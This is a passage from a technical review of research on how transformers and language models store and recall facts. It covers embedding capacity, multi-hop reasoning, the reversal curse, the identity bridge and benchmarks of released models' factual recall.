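The smallest width rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

so once N is large, doubling the number of facts adds about two dimensions. Basareh and colleagues tested whether each candidate curve missed the measurements by more than the variation between runs could explain. The test rejected a straight line and a power law but not this curve. The case for the logarithm rests on the larger sets, since a power law also passed when they left out everything above 6,240 facts. With another transformer design, OLMo-3, six dimensions were enough for 6,240 facts where the first design needed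 14, but over that shorter range the test could not tell a logarithm from a power law.

At width 8, a transformer with one layer could hold 730 facts, one with two layers 1,580 and one with sixteen layers 4,850, so sixteen times the layers gave less than seven times the facts. With a higher limit on training steps, the models with several layers might have held more, because their successful runs typically used 77% to 91% of the allowed steps, compared with 51% for one layer.

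Two further kinds of data contained regularities. In one, every relation was symmetric, as marriage is. In the other, the third relation was always the first followed by the second, as "maternal grandparent" is "mother" followed by "parent". With 360 facts or more, both needed narrower networks than random data of the same size. This conflicts with the findings of Lu and colleagues, whose models seemed to store a fact and its reversal separately, and to store the difference between two companies' longitudes separately from the longitudes themselves. Basareh and colleagues found a likely reason for the conflict. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the advantage of structured data disappeared, and the width grew roughly as N to the power 0.75. Representing each entity as a single token may also have helped, because the same vectors then serve for subjects and objects.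 The smaller networks are good evidence that training found some of the regularity, but they don't establish that a network would apply the rule to a new entity, because all the derived triples were in the training data.

### The embedding table

A width that grows with the logarithm of the number of facts is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because the embedding table has a row of d numbers for every entity. The logarithmic result sounds far better if that table isn't counted. The last row of the table below extends the fitted curve to one million entities.

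| Facts | Entities | Smallest width | Parameters outside the embedding table | Parameters in it | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 3.3 | 183 | 60 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 260 | 9 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 2,080 | 14.3 | 2,700 | 30,000 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 16,640 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,000 | 2.18 |
| 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 31 | 12,000 | 31,000,000 | 1.93 |

For a million entities with three facts each, the formula gives d = 2.756 × 14.91 − 10.09 ≈ 31 dimensions. The embedding table then has a million rows of 31 numbers, or 31 million parameters, and the rest of the network has 12d² + 15d, or about 12,000. Identifying a fact's object among a million entities takes 19.9 bits, so the three million facts contain about 60 million bits. That is 1.9 bits per parameter, close to the figure Allen-Zhu and Li reported.

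The width d also had to grow at least logarithmically with the number of entities, n. Each new entity adds three facts of log₂ n bits each, and nearly all the space for them is in that entity's own row of d numbers. If each number stores about 2 bits, d has to be about 1.5 log₂ n, which is 30 for a million entities. Basareh and colleagues' total of 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger sets supports the conclusion that training can get close to the smallest width that can store the facts. It doesn't support their suggestion that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate.

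They also cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts, apart from logarithmic factors. This doesn't reduce the amount of information to be stored either. A million random yes-or-no facts carry a million bits, so a thousand parameters would have to hold a thousand bits each. Morris and colleagues found that trained models hardly benefit from even 32 bits per parameter.

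In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues moved facts out of the embedding table by keeping the number of facts at 9,216 and varying the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table was small and the width had to rise to 45, which put about 25,000 parameters in the rest of the network. Counting all parameters, this is 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so the facts take up about the same space wherever they are stored.

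Ordinary language models resemble the second case more than the first, because their vocabulary is fixed and names consist of several tokens. Basareh and colleagues note that they did not test whether logarithmic growth survives with a fixed vocabulary. Bits per parameter are therefore the safer guide to how large a model must be to hold a real knowledge graph. A million entities with a hundred random facts each would carry about two billion bits and need about a billion parameters. Current technology can easily handle a model of this size, although the training would have to repeat each fact many times. The calculation assumes one right answer per query, as in the experiments. It therefore leaves out the queries with many answers that cause rank bottlenecks in embedding models.

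### Vectors that contain their entity's facts

If most of the parameters are in the embedding table, the rest of the network can hardly be a list of facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) explains its role with a construction in which a subject's vector contains, side by side, the answers to all the questions one can ask about it, and a small feed-forward network selects the answer to the query.

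The family is large enough for a simplified example. Give the four people the codes 00 for Ruth, 01 for Tom, 10 for Nina and 11 for Vera. Tom's vector has one block per relation:

| Block | parent of | married to | child of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's vector | 1 0 (Nina) | 1 1 (Vera) | 0 0 (Ruth) |
| Query "married to" adds | 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| After max(0, t − 1) | 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 |

Attention combines the subject's vector with the relation's. The relation's vector adds 1 to every entry of its own block, and each unit then subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The chosen block keeps its original values and the others become zero, so adding up the blocks gives 11, the code for Vera. No weight in this small network depends on who is married to whom. The blocks correspond to the roles in Smolensky's scheme, one for each relation.

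A code for N people needs entries in proportion to log N, and R relations need R blocks, so the vectors' length is of order R log N. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that 6R log N + 1 dimensions are enough for a one-layer transformer, with a feed-forward network whose width is also of order R log N. The proof applies to relations that pair subjects and answers one to one.

They then checked whether training finds anything similar, using 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations with random answers. With 128 dimensions, every model reached perfect recall. They also trained models in which the subjects' vectors stayed at their random starting values, so the other weights had to store the facts. These models needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. In further runs with 8 relations, the required dimension grew with the logarithm of N when training could adjust the vectors, and as a power of N when it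 could not.

The trained vectors contain the same information without literal blocks, in a form that is almost as easy to read. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a single table of weights that turns a subject's vector into the vector of its answer. The tables also worked on subjects not used in the fitting.

The frozen-network test is stronger evidence because it intervenes in the model. After training, Ravfogel and colleagues froze everything except the subjects' vectors and drew a new set of random facts. They calculated new subject vectors directly from the fitted tables, without any training, and the frozen network then answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. A network that had stored the old facts in its feed-forward weights would have scored at chance, as the models with random vectors nearly did. The researchers could also change a subject's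 answer for one relation by altering its vector, while its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. Correcting a fact in these small models is therefore fairly local, though it has more side effects than deleting a triple. Larger models build their representation of an entity over many layers, so the result may not carry over to them.

When the vectors are too short, the models' wrong answers are usually true of the same subject under a different relation. In the family example, this would be like answering "Vera" when asked who Tom's child is. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, recall fell to 59%, and 84% of the wrong answers were of this kind, against 0.4% by chance. The correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

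### The cost of several hops

The selector handles one hop at a time. To answer "Who is the mother of Tom's wife?" it has to find Tom's wife, Vera, and then look up her mother, but Tom's vector contains only facts about Tom. Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways a k-layer transformer can answer k-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. One is to put a lookup table of all the facts in every layer, which requires feed-forward networks with a width of order N × R. The other is to store the answers to all possible k-hop questions about a subject in that subject's vector. With R relations there are Rᵏ such questions (1,000 for ten relations and three hops), so the vector's length is of order Rᵏ log N.

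Ravfogel and colleagues also prove by counting that any transformer that answers in one pass needs either long vectors or enough other weights to store the facts. If the vectors are too short to hold even the one-hop facts, the other weights must store them. This lower bound on the size of the other weights disappears only when the vectors are long enough to hold the whole tree of k-hop answers. Between these two vector lengths, the proved minimum is much smaller than the size either method requires, and the paper leaves that gap open. The part of the bound that concerns the tree of answers also applies only to very large graphs, where the number of people, N, is at least 2R²ᵏ for R relations. For three-hop questions with ten relations, that means at least two million people, so this part doesn't apply to a graph of one million.

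Writing out the intermediate steps removes this extra requirement. Once the model has written "Vera", that name is a token in its input, and the embedding table supplies Vera's vector with all the facts about her. The same selector can then pick out her mother. A single layer with vectors of order R log N + k is therefore enough for any number of hops.

One-layer models with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions learned to answer questions of up to four hops almost perfectly with written steps, even with 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models without written steps, because they had only one layer, while both proposed methods use one layer per hop. The models with written steps also had training data that spelled out every intermediate answer.

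Johnston, Sanz and Belrose trained transformers with several layers on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The questions were about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 random relations to others and four other attributes. A model that memorised every two-hop answer separately would need about 17 times the space of the underlying facts. A model that chained two lookups would need two copies of the facts, an early one for the first hop and a later one for the second, because the calculation can't return to an earlier layer. A model that could use the same lookup for both hops would need only one copy.

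Johnston and colleagues found that the relation between model size and accuracy best fitted two stored copies of each fact when the model answered directly, and one copy when it wrote out the intermediate person. The capacity figures alone are modest evidence, because the interpretation assumes 2 bits per parameter and the same models stored only about 1.6 on simple questions. But tests on new questions also supported it. Without written steps, a model could use a fact as the second hop only if it had seen that fact as a second hop in training, even if it had learned the fact from a simple question. This may be one reason released models have trouble with multi-hop questions. A database needs only one copy of each triple, since a query can look up the same table once for each hop.

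## Training experiments on learning the rules of an ontology

Most of the capacity experiments used random facts, which a network can only memorise. The facts in an ontology follow rules, and a network that has learned the rules should be able to answer questions whose answers it was not trained on. Researchers test this by leaving entailed triples out of the training data. One such experiment dates from 1986, the year backpropagation became widely known.

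### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations, such as father, wife and niece, connect the people in each tree. The two trees give 104 questions of the form (Colin, aunt, ?). A few questions have two right answers, so there are 112 triples. Hinton trained a network on 100 of the questions and held out the other four.

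The network had one input unit for each person and one for each relation, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. The 24 person units fed into a group of six units, whose values served as the person's embedding. The relation units fed into a separate group of six. Two more layers combined the two groups, and the output layer had one unit for each person.

After 1,500 passes through the training questions, the network answered all 100 correctly, and Hinton examined its weights. The network had learned features that nobody had given it. One of the six person units separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so people in matching positions in the two family trees had similar embeddings,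 and what the network learned about one tree helped with the other. No person unit encoded sex, probably because each relation already determines the sex of the answer. One of the relation units predicted only the sex of the answer.

Features like these support what Hinton calls micro-inferences. For example, if a person belongs to the oldest generation and the relation is "husband", the answer also belongs to the oldest generation. One unit in a middle layer can encode this rule for every couple in both trees, and several such units together can narrow the answer to one person.

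The network got all four held-out questions right in one run and three of them in a second run, which started from different random weights. Eight answers is a small sample, but with 24 people to choose from, the network is unlikely to have got seven right by luck. It also could not have relied on which names occur together, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the right answer in training. In every test case, the right answer's counterpart in the other tree also became slightly active. This fits with *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), which describes the network as arguably learning by analogy.

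So even a tiny network did more than reproduce its training cases, contrary to the third premise of the sceptical argument. But the people in the test questions had appeared in other training triples. A 25th person would have needed a new input unit with untrained weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would transfer to new names. The network also worked in only one direction, so it couldn't answer a question such as (?, aunt, Jennifer). Hinton would have preferred a network that could complete a triple from any two of its terms, but he chose the smaller one because it learned faster.

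### Networks that imitate a reasoner

Symbolic reasoners can generate as many training examples of correct deduction as needed. Hitzler and colleagues compared a dozen networks that various groups trained between 2019 and 2023 to imitate reasoners. The table lists six. OWL 2 RL is a part of OWL that suits rule-based reasoners. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a network draws wrong conclusions or misses right ones.

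| Network | Logic | Task | Works on new names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | RDFS | produce consequences | no | about 100% |
| Memory network | RDFS | judge candidates | yes | 52–96% |
| Recursive reasoning network | OWL 2 RL | judge candidates | no | 99% |
| Feed-forward network | ALC | judge candidates | partly | about 97% |
| Convolutional network | OWL DL | produce consequences | no | F1 of about 0.95 |
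| Recurrent network | EL+ | produce consequences | no | little better than guessing |

The networks with the best scores work only with a fixed vocabulary. The ALC network is a partial exception because its reasoning part can be reused unchanged on a new ontology, but only after new embeddings are trained. None of the dozen networks could both produce consequences and transfer to new names. The memory network does transfer, but it only classifies whether a given statement follows. Its lowest score, 52%, would be about chance if half of the statements followed. It handled graphs of about 1,000 triples, while Hitzler and colleagues estimate that a network that also produced consequences would have practical uses at about a million triples.

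The failure on EL+ is surprising because reasoning in EL+ takes only polynomial time, so the limits from complexity theory don't explain it. To make the network learn the structure of the logic and nothing about particular names, the researchers replaced the names with random whole numbers scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With two classes and two relations, the axiom "every C1 has relation R1 to some C2" became (0, 0.5, −0.5, 1). This encoding probably made the task harder than necessary. A reasoner only has to check whether two names are the same, but this encoding places C4 between C3 and C5, and the training loss is small if the network answers C4 when the correct answer is C5. The researchers tried three designs, one of which also learned from a symbolic reasoner's intermediate steps, and none did much better than guessing.

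For RDFS, Hitzler and colleagues also tried a pointer network, which builds its output by selecting items from its input. After training on 60% of about 16,000 graphs, the network got fewer than 10% of the triples right. It had seemed a natural choice because the consequences of a graph mostly reuse names already in it.

An earlier study of the same design, with Hitzler as a co-author, had reported much better results because it scored single tokens instead of whole triples. The researchers had padded the shorter sequences to equal length with a meaningless token that is easy to predict. If the correct output is 10 triples, or 30 names, followed by 70 padding tokens, a network that gets all the padding and half of the names right scores 85% on tokens. If its errors are random, only about one triple in eight is correct, because all three names in a triple must be right. Hitzler and colleagues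 suspect that the network was learning how particular symbols relate instead of rules that hold for any symbols.

These results are weak evidence about current models. Training times in the comparison ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour, and none of the networks is a large transformer.

### Symmetric and inverse rules in transformers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained GPT-2-style transformers from random weights on text about invented people. They began with small graphs of seven triples. Some relations were symmetric, such as "friend", and others came in inverse pairs, such as "father" and "son", since every father's child in this world is a son. The graphs also included some people's jobs. They wrote each triple as a sentence in one of four wordings, and each graph as several paragraphs with different wordings.

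The training graphs stated both directions of every relation. Another 500 graphs, about other people, stated only one direction, so the text might contain "A is the father of B" without "B is the son of A". After training the networks to answer questions, Zhu and colleagues asked about the missing direction, for example "Who is the son of A?" They also tested the networks on people who appeared nowhere in the training text. In this test, the prompt stated the fact in one direction and the network had to complete the other, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of".

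With 2,000 training graphs, the networks answered more than 95% of the questions about memorised people but almost none about new ones. With 10,000 graphs, they completed 95% of the inverse statements and 97% of the symmetric ones about new people. When the prompt ended in a question, accuracy on new people rose sharply only after 20,000 graphs and reached about 85%. Accuracy on memorised people fell as the number of graphs grew, to below 5% at 200,000.

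Zhu and colleagues attribute this fall to limited capacity, since the network had to memorise more and more names, and deeper networks did better. By a rough count, though, 200,000 graphs contain at most 56 million bits, if each of the seven triples has two names of 20 bits. A network of this size has about 124 million parameters, so it would have to store less than half a bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could store well over that, so limited capacity is probably not the whole explanation.

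Variety in the text mattered as much as quantity. With 10,000 graphs, accuracy on inverse statements about new people was 13.5% with one paragraph per graph, 66.6% with five, and 95% with ten. Depth mattered less, although a single layer reached only about 10%, while two or three layers reached about 85%. Pretraining on ordinary text did not remove the threshold. A released GPT-2 model started at 6%, was still below 40% after 30,000 graphs, and jumped to 99% after 50,000.

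The tests are easier than they look. The prompts about new people contain only two names, so a network can succeed by giving the name missing from the last sentence. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such shallow matching may solve some of the questions. A harder test would include relations where the missing name does not follow, such as "A is the boss of B. B is the boss of". The questions about memorised people have a similar weakness. The names in each triple are drawn independently at random, so A is nearly always linked to just one other person, and a network can answer by recalling that person.

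The same doubt applies to their test of a longer rule, that the father of a father is a grandfather. Accuracy on new names was near zero with 50,000 training graphs and 47.6% with 100,000. If A is the father of B and B is the father of C, a network that guesses at random between B and C as A's grandchild would be right half the time, so this result is poor evidence that the network had learned to chain the two facts.

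### The reversal curse

In an RDF graph, the triple (Ruth, parent of, Tom) can be used to answer both "Whose parent is Ruth?" and "Who is Tom's parent?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on a fact in one direction don't automatically learn it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on invented facts. Some facts put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who fit the description, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. Other facts put the name first. When asked the same kind of question about these, the model never gave the right name, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one.

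The researchers tried larger models, paraphrases, more data and extra examples that stated other facts in both orders. None of this helped. However, models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they had the logical ability to do it.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the resulting 1,573 pairs, they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child. It was right for 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success, probably because most passages that mention a celebrity's parent are about the celebrity. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4's training text contained.

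Two different abilities could be missing here. A model might not know that "son" is the inverse of "father", or it might be unable to retrieve an earlier name from a later one. Zhu and colleagues separated them by varying the relation and the order of the names independently. Suppose the training text contains only "A is the father of B":

| Question | Answer | Relation | Order of names |
|---|---|---|---|
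| Who is A the father of? | B | same | same |
| Who is the son of A? | B | inverse | same |
| Who is the father of B? | A | same | reversed |
| Whose son is B? | A | inverse | reversed |

Accuracy was far lower whenever a question reversed the order used in the text, while changing the relation made little difference. With 2,000 training graphs, the networks correctly answered at most about half of the questions like "Who is the father of B?", even though the text stated the answer. They correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", where they had to infer the answer. Reversal lowered accuracy just as much for symmetric relations, which need no second relation word. The gap between the two directions nearly disappeared for jobs, which the text described in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef").

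This is strong evidence that order causes the failure, but weaker evidence that the networks learned the inverse relation, since they could answer the second question by retrieving the only person linked to A.

Order matters because a left-to-right model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so "A is the father of B" trains it to produce B after A but not A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, a left-to-right model, with GLM, which has a different training objective. On reversed questions, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept the left-to-right method but trained on every text a second time in reverse, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks but doubled the number of training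 tokens.

Diffusion language models learn to restore randomly blanked-out tokens from the context on both sides, rather than predicting text from left to right. When Zhu and colleagues trained such a model on text about their invented people, its accuracy was nearly the same in both directions, and about four percentage points higher for reversed questions.

Seeing both sides is only part of the explanation, according to Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. If the text is "A is B", the model learns to fill the gap in "_ is B", but the reversed question is "B is _", with the gap on the other side. They show for a one-layer model how the first skill can carry over to the second. Each visible word B adds

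α × Y(A, B)

to the score of A as the missing word. Y(A, B) is a stored number for how strongly B supports A, and α is the attention that B receives. With the usual ways of encoding position, position affects only α. Filling the first gap therefore raises the same Y(A, B) that the second gap needs. A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) instead, which is no help in finding A.

Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer diffusion models and one-layer left-to-right models on pairs of letters that always came in the same order. Both types were almost perfect in the trained direction. When the order was reversed, the diffusion models recovered the right letter 34% to 56% of the time, and the left-to-right models scored 0%. The researchers then changed how the diffusion model encoded position. An encoding that also alters the stored support reduced reverse accuracy on sequences of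 ten tokens from 43% to 11.5%, while one that treats the two directions more alike raised it to 99.8%. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, training on one direction steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other, but not to the level of the trained direction.

A model that easily reverses relations may also reverse them wrongly. Told that Ruth is Tom's parent, a model that merely associates the two names might conclude that Tom is Ruth's parent, as DistMult does. Jeon and colleagues say their analysis does not cover when such reuse becomes harmful.

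Wang and Sun (2025) conjecture in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that the curse arises because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle different concepts. A design that predicts internal representations instead of words overcame the curse without reversed data or two-sided context. Their explanation is compatible with the evidence on order. Left-to-right training creates the asymmetry, and a consistent representation of each person might let a network overcome it.

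### Reversal with written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can bring stored facts into its own context, where it can easily reverse them. To test how far this helps, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on documents about invented categories. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach it to search its memory in writing.

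The method worked well when the model could chain several facts. If one document stated that dogs are mammals and another that mammals are warm-blooded, with invented names in place of the real ones, the model could conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. On such syllogisms it did about as well as a model that had all the documents in its prompt. The skill carried over to a second set of categories that the reinforcement learning had not covered. The usual alternative, adding inferred statements to the training data, helped only with the categories those statements covered.

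Strict reversals, where no other chain of facts leads to the answer, remained difficult. On the data of Berglund and colleagues, the model without written reasoning failed even with 16 attempts. The model with reasoning did better, but still much worse than one given the facts in its prompt. In one successful trace, when asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled invented celebrities one by one and checked whether each one's description matched. It therefore always went from name to description, the direction in which it had learned the facts.

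This resembles finding the owner of a phone number by reading down a phone book. It can work for 120 invented celebrities, but would be very slow for a graph of a million entities. The model must first generate the right name as a candidate, which the researchers had made possible by training it to produce random names from the list. The checks were also often wrong. A database avoids the search by keeping a second index, sorted by object.

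### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that adding examples that map a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", can help a network combine two relations, even though such examples seem to add nothing to the training set. They call these examples an identity bridge. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, then used an identity bridge for reversal, where its effect is easiest to calculate.

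Suppose a one-layer network stores how strongly each input name supports each output name, and has learned that Tom's wife is Vera:

| Input | Output Tom | Output Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | d | 1 |
| Vera | x | d |

The bridge sets d to 1, and without it d is 0. The reversed question, "Who is Vera's husband?", needs a positive x, which no training example supplies. But gradient descent has a preference among the tables that fit the data. In networks of this simple kind, it tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the entries are small and the rows resemble each other. For a table with two rows and two columns, the square of this norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Here that is

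1 + 2d² + x² + 2|d² − x|.

Without the bridge, this equals (1 + |x|)², which is smallest at x = 0, so the network learns nothing about the reverse. With the bridge, it is 5 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 4 at x = 1, so the solution that minimizes it includes the reversed fact. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of couples.

Their proof assumes that the vector for "husband" is the negative of the vector for "wife", so the network already encodes that the two relations are inverses. In a test on real facts, a pretrained model with a billion parameters answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly after fine-tuning with the bridge, compared with almost none without it. Ma and colleagues also give "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" as an example of a bridge. This sentence applies the inverse axiom to one person, so it does more than repeat a name.

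Lin and colleagues trained networks on single steps, such as (Ruth, parent of, Tom) and (Tom, married to, Vera), and then asked them to combine two steps, as in "Who is the spouse of Ruth's child?" Without the bridge, the networks failed. To find out why, the researchers took the internal vector from which a GPT-2 network predicts "Tom" as Ruth's child and inserted it in place of the input "Tom" in the question about Tom's spouse. The network could not then answer "Vera". Nothing in the training data had required the network's representations of Tom as an answer and Tom as an input to have anything in common, whereas RDF uses the same symbol for both.

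With the bridge, networks answered such questions almost perfectly as long as the first step used only one relation. The arithmetic is the same as for reversal. The bridge makes the input "Tom" support both Tom and Vera. The input "Ruth" has to support Tom, and the norm is lowest if it supports Vera as well. The network thus learns a direct link from Ruth to Vera and skips the intermediate step. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut and report signs of it in released models fine-tuned on real-world facts.

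The shortcut becomes unreliable when there are more relations. If Ruth is also a colleague of Leo, whose wife is Mia, the input "Ruth" supports both Vera and Mia, and a network that only adds up the support from each word cannot choose between them. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-step relations from one to nine, in GPT-2 and in three more modern designs. When the researchers kept the bridge for only some entities, accuracy closely followed the share they had kept. The bridge therefore worked case by case, and the networks had not learned the general rule that everything is identical to itself.

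Two changes to training recovered much of the lost accuracy: starting from much smaller random weights, and using weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. In these networks, the internal vector for "Ruth's child" gradually moved towards the vector for "Tom", and accuracy on two-step questions rose as it did.

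## Tests of released language models on stored facts

In the training experiments, researchers chose the facts and knew how often a network had seen each one. They have no such control over released language models, which learn from ordinary text. The proposal to use these models as knowledge bases dates from 2019. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* credits Petroni and colleagues with first demonstrating, that year, that pretrained language models serve as implicit knowledge bases. A user could then ask a question in English instead of writing a formal query, and nobody would have to enter triples.

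A knowledge graph returns any triple it contains, whether the query starts from its subject or its object. It also joins as many triples as a query needs and gives the new answer as soon as someone corrects a triple. Released language models fall short on all three, though how far short depends heavily on whether they may write out their reasoning.

### How many facts models know

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 201 models on short factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many questions came from Wikidata, such as when a museum opened. Others asked for a little-known computer scientist's research field and one of that person's papers or systems. Among 93 open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose size is public, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

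That straight line is partly a product of the test's design. Six models of increasing size determined each question's tier, and every tier counts equally. The obscure tiers probably represent far more facts than the easy ones, so the result does not conflict with the training experiments, where capacity grew in proportion to size.

Open models of the same size from 2023 and 2026 scored about the same on stored facts, although small models have quickly caught up with older large ones on tests of reasoning. Nobody can work out an arbitrary fact, such as a founding year, from other knowledge, so better training methods do little to reduce the space it takes up in a model.

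The leading closed models recalled the most facts. In the second most obscure tier, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 17% without written reasoning and 46% with it. In the most obscure tier, the best models scored 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were probably guesses. Scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% overall, compared with 74% for the older Opus 4.6, probably because it declines more often.

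### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A language model that cannot name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test that distinguishes these cases. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

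To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence. In a second version, a question replaced the last sentence. A fact counted as stored if the model got either version right in more than half of eight attempts. For a fact to count as known, the model had to answer four ordinary questions about it correctly without the passage. Two asked for the entity that comes later in the text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two for the one that comes first.

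By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. The definitions widen the gap, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. But GPT-5 also missed many single questions about facts it had stored. It recalled 83% when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when the question reversed that order. The storage figure may be slightly high, because 100 words of context can help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. The figure also covers only facts prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia.

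Increasing a model's size mainly increases the number of facts it stores. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of errors involved stored facts. Rare facts are especially hard for models to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones. A database query finds a rare triple as reliably as a popular one.

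Calderon and colleagues also reinterpret the reversal curse, arguing that models store the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. Their evidence is that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the answers were multiple-choice. But when "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from that name and retrieve the club in the direction it learned, without a stored association from the club to the band.

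When the models could think, meaning write out intermediate text before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking also reduced GPT-5's deficit on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. The strongest models still could not recall about 11% to 12% of all the facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, thinking raised the scores of 30 models by only 2.3 points on average and did not help with the most obscure questions, which fits the idea that it helps models retrieve stored facts but cannot supply missing ones.

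Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps models answer even questions that need only one fact. The first is that the additional computation helps even when the text adds no information. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The second is that the content of the reasoning helps. Most of the benefit remained when they extracted the related facts that the model had written down, removed any statement of the answer, and supplied the list with reasoning switched off. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

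Models also don't make the best use of this ability by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) bases this conclusion on tests of four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It also reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to search their memory better.

### Chains of one to six facts

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can combine facts they demonstrably know. They drew chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, using popular entities and 30 relations that have a single value, such as director, father and year of birth. They kept 200 chains of each length and removed those with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct Wikidata link between two entities that are not neighbours in the chain. All 15 models had open weights and ran with written reasoning switched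 off.

One test question is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" In the memory condition, the model first has to answer "Who directed *Jaws*?" (Steven Spielberg) and "In what year was Steven Spielberg born?" (1946) separately. The chain counts only if it gets both right. The model then receives the combined question with no supporting facts and must answer 1946 straight away.

In the prompt condition, the two facts appear in the prompt under invented names, so the model can't rely on its memory of real films. For example, one line might give Pell Adrick as the director of Zorvane, and another might give Adrick's year of birth. Sixteen decoy chains with the same relations surround these facts, so the model has to start from the right film. The third condition supplies the facts about *Jaws* and Spielberg under their real names, among 16 real decoys, so the model can use both the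 prompt and its memory.

Detkov and colleagues give detailed results for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. On two-hop questions, the models answered 37% to 64% correctly from memory and 100% when the facts were in the prompt. On three-hop questions, they still answered at least 94% correctly from the prompt. From four hops on, they answered at most 12% correctly from memory, although they had stored every fact in every chain. Kimi's accuracy from the prompt also fell, to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. The other two models were at chance at six hops. With real names in the prompt, six-hop accuracy was 36% to 71%. Memory probably supports each step in that condition, but real names may also help a model rule out decoys.

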